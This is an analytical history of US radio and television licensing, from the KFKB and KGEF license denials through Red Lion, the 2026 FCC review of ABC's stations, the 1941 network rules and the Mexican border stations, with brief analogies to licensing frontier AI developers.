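Brinkley was famous for an operation that implanted goat glands in men. According to Kahn (1973), Brinkley's station, KFKB in Milford, was among the most popular in the country for several years, to the dismay of the American Medical Association. Kahn's *Documents of American Broadcasting* reprints the court opinions in both cases.

The station was part of a medical business. Listeners wrote to Brinkley about their symptoms, and he answered them on the air in the "medical question box", which ran for half an hour three times a day. He usually told them to buy one or more of his own medicines, which the public knew only by number. Druggists paid a fee on sales of some of these medicines, and the fees went to the station.

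On April 1, 1930, Brinkley prescribed for 44 people he knew only from their letters, and told 34 of them to buy his medicines. He diagnosed one patient with gallstones, immediately corrected this to kidney stones, and recommended three numbered medicines and plenty of water. From February to April that year, the druggists' association and Brinkley's hospital supplied about nine-tenths of the station's $37,901 income.

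KFKB applied to renew its license in March 1930. The commission held three days of hearings in May and denied the renewal. The commissioners found that prescribing for unseen patients was "inimical to the public health and safety", and that Brinkley ran the station only in his personal interest. The appeals court in Washington let KFKB stay on the air during the appeal.

The court upheld the refusal on February 2, 1931, in *KFKB Broadcasting Association v. Federal Radio Commission*. Judge Charles Robb reasoned that the commission had to consider the quality of each station's service because frequencies were limited. He held that a station's past conduct was important evidence of how it would behave in the future, quoting the Gospel of Matthew, "by their fruits ye shall know them". KFKB called the refusal censorship, but Robb answered that the commission had not tried to examine any program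 before broadcast and had only taken note of what the station had already done.

The commission had a good case on public health. A doctor cannot reliably tell gallstones from kidney stones by reading a letter, and Brinkley made money when he prescribed. A rule against prescribing on the air for patients a doctor had not examined would have dealt with the danger more narrowly. The commission could also have cut KFKB's power or hours, as it did with other stations, but Brinkley could still have prescribed to a smaller audience or for fewer hours.

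The finding about personal interest could apply to many other stations, because department stores, newspapers and radio manufacturers had all opened stations to promote their businesses. Robb wrote that broadcasting should not be "a mere adjunct of a particular business", and that the band had no room for "every business or school of thought". The court had now adopted language very similar to what the commission used in 1929 against what it called propaganda stations.

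Robb also defined censorship narrowly, as the review of scripts before broadcast, so closing a station over its past programs did not count. But closing a station also prevents all its future programs, and Robb himself considered many of KFKB's programs "entertaining and unobjectionable". Brinkley was still able to broadcast to Americans later, from a station in Mexico.

### Shuler's attacks on officials and churches

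Robert Shuler, the minister of Trinity Methodist Church, South, in Los Angeles, started broadcasting on KGEF in 1926. The magazine Radio Doings wrote that he "was the whole show" there and that his audience became one of the largest in the country. *"Fighting Bob" Shuler and KGEF* (Orbison, 1975) describes how Shuler used the station to attack city officials and organizations.

Many citizens protested when KGEF applied to renew its license in September 1930. The commission's examiner heard ninety witnesses and recommended renewal, but the commissioners overruled him and took KGEF off the air in November 1931. They objected to Shuler's attacks on the Catholic Church and found his broadcasts "sensational rather than instructive". They also cited his two convictions for trying to obstruct justice through his radio talks.

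Unlike Brinkley, Shuler could not broadcast during his appeal, because the court refused to suspend the commission's decision. His lawyer was Louis Caldwell, the commission's former general counsel. On December 8, 1931, while the case was still before the appeals court, Caldwell asked the Supreme Court to step in, according to Broadcasting's *Counsel Asks Writ Of Supreme Court In Shuler Appeal*. The request did not help, and Shuler had been off the air for a year when the appeals court ruled.

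In the D.C. Circuit's *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Com'n* (1932), Judge Duncan Groner upheld the commission and listed the broadcasts that troubled the court. Shuler had accused judges of immoral acts, called the city's labor temple a bootlegging and gambling joint, and made slighting remarks about Jews. When asked to justify his accusations, he could say only that they were his own sentiments. He had also said on air that he had damaging information about an unnamed prominent man and would reveal it unless he received a contribution of $100, and several people sent money.

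Groner accepted that the First Amendment protects people from "previous restraints" on what they publish and lets the government punish abuses afterwards. But he did not think it entitled anyone to a radio license. He thought Shuler could criticize officials and religions as freely as before, but could not demand a frequency for doing so. Groner feared that radio would become "a scourge" if broadcasters had to answer for slander only when a victim sued.

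Shuler also argued that the commission had taken his property without due process. Groner compared the license to a wharf that a lumber company had built in Norfolk harbor, out to the line that officials then allowed. The government later moved the line and made the company remove the roughly 200 feet of wharf beyond it, but owed the company no compensation. On this view, anyone who invests relying on a government permit takes the risk that the government will withdraw it.

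Some of Shuler's conduct was already illegal. Courts had punished him for contempt, the people he defamed could sue him, and prosecutors could have investigated the demand for $100. But attacking a church or being sensational was legal, and the licensing system let the commission punish those broadcasts too, by taking away the station.

### Why a newspaper had more protection

In June 1931, five months before KGEF closed, the Supreme Court protected a newspaper that was at least as abusive as KGEF's broadcasts. Jay Near and Howard Guilford's Minneapolis paper, the Saturday Press, was viciously antisemitic and accused the police of conniving with Jewish gangsters. It also uncovered real crimes, and Teaching American History's *Near v. Minnesota* recounts that its stories led to a local gangster's conviction.

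A 1925 Minnesota law allowed courts to shut down a "malicious, scandalous, and defamatory" newspaper unless its publisher could show that its charges were true and printed with good motives. A state court shut down the Saturday Press, and its publishers risked punishment for contempt if they kept publishing it. The Supreme Court overturned the order 5–4 as a prior restraint, a government act that stops speech before it happens.

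Chief Justice Hughes called Minnesota's procedure "the essence of censorship". He allowed a few exceptions, such as a ban on publishing troop movements in wartime. Otherwise, people defamed by a newspaper could sue it for libel, but the state could not silence it in advance.

Shuler faced much the same procedure as Near. He had to show that his station served the public, he could not support his accusations, and the government ended his broadcasts. Groner cited *Near* but distinguished forbidding speech from withdrawing a permit.

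This distinction has some merit. The Minnesota order stopped Near from publishing that kind of newspaper at all, while Shuler could still preach and print. KGEF's broadcasts also kept other stations off its channel, whereas one newspaper does not prevent another from appearing. But broadcasting without a license was a crime, so Shuler could speak anywhere except on his own radio station.

The opinions in *Near* also make the distinction harder to defend. Hughes warned that if a court could demand proof of a publisher's truthfulness and motives, a legislature could give the same power to "an administrative officer", and complete censorship would be only a step away. In dissent, Justice Pierce Butler defended the Minnesota law partly because a court applied it. He argued that the restraints English writers had condemned were different because they subjected the press to "the arbitrary will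 of an administrative officer". Neither justice was discussing radio, but both treated control by a licensing official as a classic form of censorship.

The Supreme Court declined to review Shuler's case in 1933, so it did not have to explain how the two rulings fit together.

### WEVD and the fear of losing a license

The commission could influence a station's programs without refusing it a license. Hazlett (2018), in *Making the Fairness Doctrine Great Again*, writes that when the New York socialist station WEVD and the labor station WCFL came up for renewal in 1929, the commission warned against propaganda stations and restricted the two stations' power and hours. In his account, both then adopted mainstream programs to avoid financial ruin.

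WEVD had good reason to worry. In 1931 a commission examiner recommended against renewing its license. The commissioners renewed it anyway, but two of them dissented, according to the Broadcasters' News Bulletin (1931). That same week, the commission refused to renew four other stations' licenses and limited another station to daylight hours.

Hazlett's account is less convincing for WCFL, which started carrying NBC programs as part of a deal with the network. The commission's restrictions weakened WCFL's position in the negotiations but were not the only reason its programs changed.

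Even a small risk of losing the license could make an owner cautious. Hoover had said that a good station cost more than $150,000 to build. If a controversial talk raised the chance of losing the license by two percentage points, it would cost the owner $3,000 on average, plus the cost of lawyers and trips to Washington. Few talks were worth that much to a station. The owner faced the same risk at the next renewal, which in the early 1930s was never more than six months away.

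An owner who drops a program for this reason has no official decision to appeal. The effect is also hard to measure, because there is no record of the talks that stations decided not to broadcast. The small number of stations that lost their licenses over their programs is therefore poor evidence that the others spoke freely.

Licensing can also expose a company's unlicensed businesses to pressure. The Washington Post's owner also had television stations, and Hazlett describes how their license renewals met with unusual challenges and delays during the Watergate investigation. The company's share price fell sharply. He implies that the Nixon White House was behind the challenges but offers no proof. The Post kept reporting on Watergate, though a company with less money or nerve might not have.

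Frontier AI developers could come under similar pressure, since people ask their models about politics and politicians. If an agency could judge each license renewal by a general public-interest standard, a developer might change its models' answers to please the agency without being ordered to. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting the grounds for refusing a license to specific dangers.

### *Red Lion* and the scarcity rationale

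In 1969, the Supreme Court issued its best-known defense of treating broadcasters differently from newspapers. The case concerned the fairness doctrine, an FCC policy that required stations to cover important public issues and to do so fairly. The policy resembled the FRC's 1929 demand that stations leave room for opposing views. Two of its rules required a station to offer reply time to anyone personally attacked on its broadcasts and to the opponents of any candidate it endorsed. Broadcasters argued that the First Amendment let them say whatever they wanted on their frequencies and exclude whomever they chose.

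In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld rules that required broadcasters to let others reply in certain cases. The Court gave the example of 100 people who want licenses when there are only 10 frequencies. It reasoned that the First Amendment cannot give all 100 a right to a license, and that those who get one have no better constitutional claim than the rest. Since the government could have made many people share each frequency, with a few hours for each, the Court held that it could also take the milder step of giving the frequency to one licensee and requiring that licensee to let others reply in certain cases.

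The justices added that the First Amendment exists to give the public access to ideas, so the right of "viewers and listeners, not the right of the broadcasters" came first. They worried that without such rules, station owners and a few networks could keep anyone they disagreed with off the air.

The broadcasters predicted that stations would avoid controversial subjects if covering them meant giving free time to their critics. The justices called this "at best speculative" and pointed out that the networks had not said they would stop covering such subjects. The justices were willing to reconsider if experience showed that the rules reduced coverage.

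*Red Lion* is easier to defend than *Trinity Methodist*. The reply rules let someone else respond and left the original speaker on the air, while the commission had taken Shuler off it. A shortage of frequencies requires somebody to choose among applicants, but it does not mean the choice should depend on their opinions. The government could draw lots, for example, or pick the applicants with the best equipment.

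Five years after *Red Lion*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a right of reply for newspapers. A 1913 Florida law gave political candidates this right, and Pat Tornillo, who was running for the state legislature, invoked it against the Miami Herald. The justices acknowledged the argument that a few owners had a monopoly on the news, but they thought editors would avoid controversy if they had to print replies. Hazlett stresses that the broadcasters in *Red Lion* had warned of the same danger.

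He thinks experience proved the broadcasters right. In the 1960s, he writes, Democratic operatives secretly monitored conservative stations that opposed President Kennedy's nuclear test ban treaty, then sent small stations hundreds of demands for free time to reply. Their aim was to make it too expensive to broadcast the administration's critics. This is good evidence that people could abuse the doctrine, but we can't tell from it how much controversial programming stations dropped overall.

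Other critics focus on scarcity. The government caused some of it when the FCC held back cable television in the 1960s and 1970s to protect broadcast stations from competition. Cable and the internet have since given viewers far more choice than they had in 1969, and many people now watch ABC without an antenna. The FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987, but the Supreme Court has not overruled *Red Lion*, and broadcasters still need licenses.

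### The FCC's review of ABC's stations

ABC owns eight television stations, including ones in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. In April 2026 the FCC ordered all eight to apply early to renew their licenses, although the first renewals were not due until October 2028. According to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026), the FCC had not used this power for more than fifty years and had never reviewed all of one network's stations at once.

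The order came a day after President Donald Trump called for ABC to fire the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel (Commander, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*, 2026). Officially, the FCC was investigating whether ABC's parent company, Disney, had discriminated in employment through its diversity policies. The FCC said it ordered the early renewals because it could not get the documents it needed from ABC (Inquisitr, *Judge Loren AliKhan bars FCC from early review of ABC licenses*, 2026).

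In July, FCC chairman Brendan Carr defended the agency's actions against ABC, arguing that broadcasters "struck a deal with the American people" (WGAU, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*, 2026). He said they get free access to airwaves worth billions of dollars and in exchange must serve the public interest. He said this duty ruled out distorted news, hoaxes and discrimination, and that he hoped to see a more trusted news media.

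ABC argued that the FCC had singled out its stations because the administration disliked its programs and had openly called for ABC to lose its licenses. In a filing the day before Carr's interview, ABC described the review as "a signal to every media company in the country". ABC and Disney sued in August. PBS News' *ABC and Trump's FCC battle in federal court over free speech* (2026) reports that at a hearing in October, the companies' lawyer compared the review to a looming guillotine and said it was already affecting editorial decisions, weeks before the midterm elections.

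Judge Loren AliKhan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted a preliminary injunction against the review on November 25. *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026) mentions both that court and the appeals court above it, but the copy of the order that Reason links to comes from the district court's docket.

AliKhan wrote that ABC was likely to win its First Amendment claim and called it "not a close case". To show retaliation, ABC had to connect its speech to an official action serious enough to discourage an ordinary broadcaster from speaking. AliKhan thought the early review was serious enough because ABC could lose its licenses. She inferred the connection from the timing and from Carr's habit of following the president's complaints, which she said he had taken "as his marching orders".

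On the evidence so far, ABC has the better argument. Carr's description of the bargain is close to the reasoning in *Red Lion*, and it would support reasonable duties that applied to every broadcaster. The dispute over documents could explain why the FCC chose ABC. But neither explains why the agency revived a power it had not used for half a century, or why it did so the day after the president attacked Kimmel.

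The FCC called the ruling "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law", and Carr said the agency would appeal. The agency is also conducting a broader inquiry into broadcasters' public-interest duties. Coats (2026), in *Gomez*, notes that the injunction came weeks before an FCC vote that relies on the same standard.

AliKhan took a much broader view of how licensing can harm speech than the appeals court had in the 1930s. Robb did not consider it censorship to close a station over its past programs, while AliKhan thought that even starting a renewal proceeding could violate the First Amendment if officials did it to punish speech. The rulings do not directly conflict, because Robb was deciding whether the commission could consider KFKB's programs at all, not whether it had a political motive.

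ABC also had unusually good evidence of motive. The president and Carr had complained in public, and the early review clearly departed from normal practice. In 1930, when every broadcaster's license lasted only 90 days, a hostile review would have looked routine. Longer licenses therefore give a station some protection, because officials who want to punish it have to do something out of the ordinary.

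The injunction does not stop the FCC from pressuring ABC in other ways. *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026) reports that AliKhan refused to ban "any actions, formal or informal" that might coerce the network, because ABC had not said what threats it expected beyond the early review. The FCC is also trying to apply the equal-time rule for candidates to ABC's talk show The View, which it had exempted as a news program in 2002. The stations must still ask the FCC to renew their licenses on the normal schedule, which begins in 2028.

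## Could the licensing agency restrain the dominant networks?

In 1941 the FCC banned most of the contract terms that NBC and CBS used to keep their stations away from rivals. The Supreme Court upheld the rules in 1943, and NBC sold one of its two networks, which became ABC. This episode is the best evidence against the view that licensing leads only to regulatory capture, in which a regulator favors the firms it regulates. But the rules came fourteen years after the Radio Act, and NBC and CBS still dominated network radio in 1950.

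### How the networks held their stations

A network sent its programs over leased telephone lines to stations that broadcast them simultaneously. The FCC's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941) describes three companies with national networks. NBC, a subsidiary of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), ran two, called Red and Blue. CBS and the Mutual Broadcasting System each ran one. Mutual started in 1934 and belonged largely to the Chicago Tribune and the department store Macy's.

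NBC and CBS owned some stations in large cities, but most of their outlets were independent stations with affiliation contracts. An affiliate received a share of the advertising money, as well as programs it could not have afforded to make. In 1938 the two companies kept 73 percent of their $44.3 million in network sales and paid the rest to 253 affiliates, though they also paid for telephone lines and unsponsored programs.

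CBS had barred its affiliates from carrying other networks' programs since 1927. NBC added exclusivity to its contracts in 1936, after some of its affiliates had begun to carry Mutual programs. That year it also lengthened its standard contract from one year to five. The longer term bound only the station, because NBC could still leave on a year's notice. An NBC vice president testified that competitors had been willing to sign up NBC's stations and wait for their one-year contracts to run out.

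The networks also had "option time", hours they could claim for a sponsored program on 28 days' notice even if the station had other plans for them. NBC's option time covered about eight hours a day at most of its affiliates, including the valuable evening hours from 8 to 11. CBS had an option on the whole day. NBC's head of sales thought an advertising campaign generally needed at least 13 weeks to work, so a local sponsor or rival network took a considerable risk by building a program in hours NBC could take back on four weeks' notice. Yet in 1938 NBC filled only 58 percent of its optioned hours on the main Red stations and 19 percent on the main Blue ones.

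In 1939, Mutual had the sole radio rights to the World Series, with Gillette as sponsor, and offered the games to NBC and CBS affiliates as well as its own. NBC and CBS told their affiliates to respect their exclusive contracts, so some stations that wanted the games had to turn them down. The FCC concluded that thousands of potential listeners missed the series.

NBC's second network, Blue, made it even harder for a rival to find stations. Red and Blue shared studios, announcers and engineers, and NBC did not keep separate accounts for them. Red carried about three-quarters of the sponsored programs. In Milwaukee, Toledo, Salt Lake City and Jacksonville, both Red and Blue had outlets and Mutual had none. The FCC thought Blue acted as a buffer for the more profitable Red by occupying stations that a competitor could have used.

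### The investigation of 1938 to 1941

The FCC opened its investigation in March 1938. The year before, members of Congress had introduced at least four resolutions calling for an inquiry into monopoly in broadcasting, according to *The Impact of the FCC's Chain Broadcasting Rules* (1951), a comment in the Yale Law Journal. Hearings ran from November 1938 to May 1939 and produced 8,713 pages of testimony.

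The FCC counted the stations that NBC and CBS owned or supplied at the end of 1938:

| Type of station | On NBC or CBS | All commercial stations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear channel | 50 | 52 | 96% |
| Regional, full-time | 146 | 204 | 72% |
| Local, full-time | 53 | 227 | 23% |
| All types, including part-time | 267 | 660 | 40% |

NBC and CBS had more than 85 percent of the country's nighttime broadcasting, measured by power. Exclusive contracts kept newcomers off nearly all the clear channels created in 1928. The only two clear-channel stations outside the NBC and CBS networks were WGN in Chicago and WOR in Newark, whose owners controlled Mutual.

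The networks had a serious argument for exclusivity. NBC spent heavily on unsponsored programs, such as symphony concerts, to build an audience for its affiliates. If another network could sell advertising to that audience, NBC would have less reason to pay for the concerts. NBC also said it needed five-year contracts to justify investing in studios.

The evidence did not support either claim well. NBC had supplied unsponsored programs for about ten years before it required exclusivity, and it had built 11 of its 17 studio plants while its contracts still lasted one year. It also promised advertisers nothing beyond 52 weeks. The timing of the 1936 changes fits much better with a wish to stop Mutual.

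Mutual behaved similarly in 1940, after a proposed fourth company threatened to take some of its stations. It added exclusivity and option time to its most important contracts. It also asked the FCC to ban exclusivity only in cities with three or fewer comparable full-time stations. The FCC refused because the narrower ban would have helped the existing networks compete with one another while protecting them all from newcomers.

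### The rules of May 1941

The FCC issued eight rules on May 2, 1941, with two of its seven commissioners dissenting. It softened three of them in October and postponed a fourth after the networks objected. The table combines the FCC's original order with the changes that the Yale comment describes.

| Subject | Rule of May 1941 | Change in October 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Other networks' programs | A network may not stop an affiliate from carrying them | None |
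| Programs an affiliate turns down | The affiliate may not stop the network from offering them to another local station | The affiliate may keep the right to first choice |
| Length of contract | One year at most | Two years at most |
| Option time | None | Up to three hours in each of four parts of the day, on 56 days' notice |
| Rejecting programs | A station may refuse programs it reasonably thinks unsuitable | None |
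| Stations a network owns | No two covering the same area, and none where this would substantially restrain competition | None |
| Two networks under one owner | No station may affiliate with such a company if the networks overlap | Postponed indefinitely |
| Advertising rates | A network may not control what a station charges for its own time | None |

The FCC licensed stations but not networks, and had no direct power over the networks. Congress had, however, authorized "special regulations applicable to radio stations engaged in chain broadcasting". Six of the rules therefore began "No license shall be granted to a standard broadcast station having any contract" and then described the kind of contract the FCC wanted to stop.

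Licenses then lasted a year, so a station that kept a forbidden contract could soon lose its right to broadcast. The rule against double networks put the license of every NBC affiliate at risk, whether the station belonged to the Red or the Blue network. NBC could remove that risk only by giving up one of the two networks. An agency that licensed frontier AI developers could put similar pressure on companies it did not license, for example by refusing a license to any developer that signed an exclusive contract with a cloud provider.

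NBC's chairman warned that ending exclusivity would destroy "the American system of network broadcasting". Its president, Niles Trammell, took the company's case to a Senate committee in June 1941 (*Statement by Niles Trammell*, 1941). The FCC correctly called such predictions exaggerated. Network sales rose from about $80 million in 1941 to an estimated $128 million in 1949, according to the Yale comment.

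### *NBC v. United States*

NBC and CBS sued in October 1941. A lower court dismissed their suits for lack of jurisdiction, the Supreme Court revived them in 1942, and the rules stayed on hold in the meantime. On May 10, 1943, the Supreme Court upheld the rules by five votes to two.

NBC argued that the FCC could regulate only the technical side of radio. Justice Felix Frankfurter answered that this would make the agency "a kind of traffic officer" whose only job was to keep stations from interfering with each other. He reasoned that because there were too few frequencies for everyone, the FCC also had to decide what the traffic should consist of. He acknowledged that the act did not explicitly mention rules on network contracts, but he thought Congress had given the agency "not niggardly but expansive powers" because it was legislating for a new and changing field.

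NBC also argued that if "public interest" could cover business contracts, the phrase was too vague to be constitutional. Frankfurter relied on the Court's 1933 ruling that the phrase took its meaning from its context. On free speech, he held that nobody had a constitutional right "to use the facilities of radio without a license" (quoted in MTSU's *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States (1943)*). The FCC did not violate the First Amendment by refusing a license on valid grounds under the act. Frankfurter added that the case would be wholly different if the agency chose among applicants by their political, economic or social views.

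Justice Frank Murphy dissented, joined by Owen Roberts, who had written the *Sanders Brothers* opinion in favor of competition three years earlier. Murphy objected that the Court was giving the FCC "power which the Congress has not granted". The majority's reading was stronger, because the clause on chain broadcasting would have little use if the FCC could not regulate the arrangements between stations and networks. But Murphy's concern about the method had some merit, because an agency that can attach conditions to a license can regulate almost anyone who does business with the license holder. The National Association of Broadcasters' *NAB 1943 Special Legislative Bulletins* (1943) went further and warned that the ruling gave the FCC "complete control of radio broadcasting".

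### From the Blue Network to ABC

The FCC had postponed the rule on double networks to give NBC time to find a buyer for Blue. Edward Noble, who had made his money from Life Savers candy, bought it for $8 million in a sale completed in October 1943. The purchase included stations in New York, Chicago and San Francisco and affiliation agreements with 168 other stations. The network later became the American Broadcasting Company (ABC).

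NBC faced antitrust pressure as well as the threat to licenses. In December 1941 the Justice Department sued NBC and CBS in a case that closely followed the FCC's findings, and it dropped the case after the Supreme Court's ruling. Antitrust law might therefore have produced a similar result without a licensing agency, though prosecutors would have needed to collect much of the same evidence.

### A third strong network, but few competitors

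The Yale comment calls ABC "the one solid achievement" of the rules and their overall impact "slight". ABC did give listeners something different. It sold time to labor unions, broadcast a reading of John Hersey's *Hiroshima*, and filled less of the day with soap operas. But the older networks stayed well ahead in advertising sales:

| Network | Radio advertising sales, January to August 1950 | Share of the four |
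|---|---|---|
| CBS | $45.2 million | 37% |
| NBC | $41.9 million | 34% |
| ABC | $24.1 million | 20% |
| Mutual | $10.6 million | 9% |

In 1938, NBC and CBS had about 96 percent of national network sales. By 1950 their share had fallen to about 72 percent, mostly because NBC's Blue network had changed owners. Mutual's share roughly doubled from a very low base, and three attempts to start another national network failed.

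The ban on exclusivity had little effect. About 30 NBC or CBS stations also carried Mutual programs in 1938, but by the end of 1949 only 16 stations, all small, belonged to two national networks. By then the number of AM stations had more than doubled since 1941, so each network could usually find its own station in every city. A station that wanted to choose among networks could end up with none. WSAY in Rochester, New York, carried both ABC and Mutual programs without becoming a regular affiliate of either, and earned more than $200,000 in 1947. Both networks then moved to new local stations, and WSAY lost $52,000 the following year.

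The FCC was also reluctant to carry out its threat. It thoroughly investigated only one network, the Don Lee network on the Pacific coast, and found extensive violations in 1949. It withdrew no licenses. Closing a popular station would have punished its listeners as well as its owner, so the penalty was hard to use against a large group of stations.

Some of the rules even hurt the weaker networks. NBC and CBS had already filled their affiliates' best hours with popular programs, while ABC needed new hours and had to persuade stations to give them up. ABC told the FCC that uncooperative affiliates had cost it almost $4 million in advertising contracts in 1948.

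In *Trying to Promote Network Entry* (2014), the economist Stanley Besen judges the FCC's efforts to help new networks "largely ineffectual", from these rules through its later ones for television and cable. He concludes that new networks appeared only when the government removed its own barriers to entry. This is a fair criticism of the FCC's wider policy, but it undervalues the breakup of NBC. The sale created a lasting competitor, and NBC had shown no sign of wanting to sell before the FCC forced it to.

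### Why did it take fourteen years?

The 1927 act included the clause on chain broadcasting, so the Federal Radio Commission could have written similar rules from the start. Its one early attempt, a limit on duplicate programs, never took effect. Both commissions also approved most of NBC's and CBS's purchases of stations and kept renewing the licenses. In 1938, eleven years after CBS introduced exclusivity, the FCC said it still did not have enough information to regulate network contracts.

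The delay is partly excusable. NBC introduced its most restrictive terms only in 1936, and before Mutual there was no rival national network for them to shut out. Mutual's arrival gave the FCC a well-financed witness against the older companies, and Congress was pressing for action. The agency also gained a determined chairman, James Lawrence Fly. The historian Richard John (2025) cites Fly's campaign against NBC and CBS as a reason to think that critics have unfairly accused the early FCC of serving the networks.

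John's defense is more convincing for the FCC under Fly than for the commissioners before him. The delay also weakened the remedy. The FCC wrote in 1941 that if it were starting afresh, it might well separate station ownership from network ownership entirely. But by then it thought the two businesses were too interwoven to separate in cities such as New York and Chicago, so it let each network keep a station there.

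### Other uses of the same power

The FCC under Fly also used licensing to control opinions. In January 1941, four months before it issued the network rules, it declared in a license renewal case that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate". Stations took this as a ban on editorials. According to John, President Roosevelt wanted to keep newspaper publishers from owning radio stations, partly because he expected better treatment from broadcasters, whose licenses his administration's FCC controlled.

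The 1943 ruling made this kind of control easier to defend in court. MTSU describes it as the cornerstone of the FCC's later rules on program content, including the fairness doctrine. The FCC can still influence a network through its stations, as it tried to do in 2026 by reviewing ABC's licenses early. The network rules were much less open to abuse than that review because the FCC held public hearings, published its reasons and applied the same terms to every network, regardless of what it aired.

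## Why did national licensing depend on agreements with other countries?

An American license protected a station only from other American stations. The United States government could not order a transmitter in Canada, Cuba or Mexico off a channel. At night, a powerful transmitter in one of those countries could spoil reception hundreds of miles inside the United States. A foreign government could also license someone the Federal Radio Commission had turned down. The United States reached an informal understanding with Canada in the mid-1920s but had none with Mexico, which licensed several very powerful stations for American listeners in the 1930s. An agreement that divided the channels among the countries of the region did not take effect until 1941.

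### Six channels for Canada

Hoover's department promised to keep American stations off six of the 96 broadcast channels: 690, 730, 840, 910, 960 and 1030 kHz. The Whitehead Museum's *Radio XER & XERA*, a local history from Del Rio, Texas, dates this division of channels to 1924.

The promise to Canada depended on Hoover's control over American stations. WJAZ violated the arrangement in 1926, and dozens of other stations soon did the same. The government could keep the promise only after the Radio Act gave it the power to assign frequencies. In May 1932 the two countries confirmed and extended the arrangement in an exchange of letters.

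American stations had the other 90 channels. Mexico had no channel of its own, although it had more people than Canada, and Cuba had none either. The lack of channels mattered more as both countries developed broadcasting.

### The Washington conference of 1927

In October 1927, less than eight months after signing the Radio Act, Coolidge opened an international radio conference in Washington, with Hoover presiding. According to Terrelle's *The International Radiotelegraph Conference of Washington, 1927* (1928), nearly 300 government delegates attended, along with about 75 people from communication companies and other organizations. Delegates of 78 governments, some of them colonial, signed the resulting convention on November 25. Canada, Cuba and Mexico were among the signatories. The previous international rules dated from 1912 and, as White notes, largely left out local services such as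 broadcasting.

The new rules are in the ITU's *General Regulations annexed to the International Radiotelegraph Convention* (1928). (The ITU, or International Telecommunication Union, is the body that now oversees such agreements.) Every private transmitter had to have a license from the government of its own country. A government could assign any frequency to a station as long as this caused no interference with another country's services. Stations that could cause serious interference abroad also had to follow a table that divided the spectrum among different uses. These are some of its entries:

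| Frequencies (kHz) | Use |
|---|---|
| 485 to 515 | Distress and calling signals, mainly for ships |
| 550 to 1,300 | Broadcasting |
| 1,300 to 1,500 | Broadcasting, except for one frequency (1,365 kHz) for ships |
| 6,000 to 6,150 | Broadcasting over long distances |
| 7,000 to 7,300 | Amateurs |

The table separated broadcasters from ships and amateurs, but it did not divide the broadcast channels among countries. The delegates left some questions to regional agreements, such as how to share certain lower frequencies that Europeans used for broadcasting and other regions used for ships and aircraft. If two countries' stations interfered with each other, their governments had to work out a solution. If they failed, either government could take the dispute to arbitration. The delegates voted 38 to 10 to make arbitration compulsory, over opposition led by Britain and Japan, according to *The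 International Radiotelegraph Conference of Washington* (1928).

Under the regulations, governments also had to choose frequencies for new stations that would avoid interference, as far as possible, with existing stations on an international register. This helped the United States, which had filled most of the broadcast band before its neighbors had many stations. It gave the country something close to a claim against Mexico to the channels it had used first, although Congress had just made American broadcasters give up any such claim of their own.

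The conference founded a technical committee, later known as the CCIR, to study technical and operating questions, according to ITU's *Historical Highlights*. The committee was advisory and did not assign channels to countries. *Time* reported that the conference ended without "broils", which was easier because the delegates had left neighboring countries to settle the hardest question among themselves.

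### Why Mexico licensed border stations

A Mexican station powerful enough to reach remote parts of Mexico at night was bound to interfere with an American or Canadian one. Mexico could either limit itself to weak stations or ignore how the United States and Canada had divided the broadcast frequencies. Mexico was also not a party to the 1929 agreement among the United States, Canada, Cuba and Newfoundland on how to assign higher frequencies, which were used mostly for purposes other than ordinary broadcasting (U.S. State Department's *Arrangement between the United States, Canada, Cuba, and Newfoundland*).

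Texas Co-op Power, a regional magazine, attributes the Mexican government's tolerance of the border stations to this exclusion. The government had no clear channels to lose if the United States retaliated, and the interference gave it something to bargain with. The stations also brought in American money. The first, XED in Reynosa, started broadcasting in 1930, according to the entry *Roth, Durell M* in SNAC, a directory of archives.

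After Brinkley lost his Kansas license, the Chamber of Commerce in Del Rio invited him to build a station across the Rio Grande in Villa Acuña, as WNYC Studios' *The X Factor* recounts. His new station, XER, opened in 1931 at 735 kHz, halfway between a Canadian channel and an American one. According to the Whitehead Museum's account, XER had 500 kilowatts of power and could drown out any station within 50 kHz. That range covered ten channels, though XER would drown them out only where its signal was very strong.

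Norman Baker followed in 1933. He had no medical training, and the authorities had closed his Iowa station for promoting his cancer treatments. He built the station XENT in Nuevo Laredo and told patients to "Phone 666 upon arrival in Laredo, Texas." The governor of Texas sent Rangers to the border to arrest him on an Iowa charge of practicing medicine without a license, but he stayed in Mexico.

By March 1934, five high-powered stations along the border had American backers and broadcast mainly in English. Another was under construction and three more were planned, according to the House Committee on Merchant Marine, Radio, and Fisheries' *Regulation of American Broadcasting Companies Operating Across the International Border* (1934). The committee listed authorized powers of 500, 220, 150 and 10 kilowatts for four of the five stations and did not know the fifth. The American limit was 50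 kilowatts. Signal strength rises with the square root of power, so, other things being equal, a 500-kilowatt station's signal is about three times as strong as a 50-kilowatt station's and 22 times as strong as a 1-kilowatt station's.

The commission had denied licenses to the operators of two of the five stations, presumably Brinkley and Baker. The others may have come to Mexico for different reasons, since a large audience and few limits on transmitter power would attract any advertiser.

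These stations did not break the 1927 rule that every transmitter must have a license, because Mexico had licensed them. The rule did not require one government to respect another's decision to refuse someone a license. The United States did, however, have a legitimate complaint about interference.

### Failed talks and a law against the studios

In 1933 the Mexican foreign minister, Puig, invited the United States, Canada, Newfoundland, Cuba and six Central American countries to a regional radio conference (*The Mexican Minister for Foreign Affairs (Puig) to the American Ambassador*). The U.S. State Department told its delegates that interference from Mexican and Cuban stations was the "most pressing problem" and would be difficult to resolve (*The Acting Secretary of State to the American Delegation*). The countries met in Mexico City that summer but failed to reach an agreement, mainly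 because they could not settle how many clear channels Mexico should get.

The Federal Radio Commission then tried to cut off the stations' programs. Brinkley had moved his hospital to Texas and spoke from a studio there, connected by wire to the transmitter in Mexico. The commission could not regulate the transmitter, but the studio was in the United States. In February 1934 its chairman, Eugene Sykes, asked Congress to require a permit for such studios, and he named Brinkley as a target.

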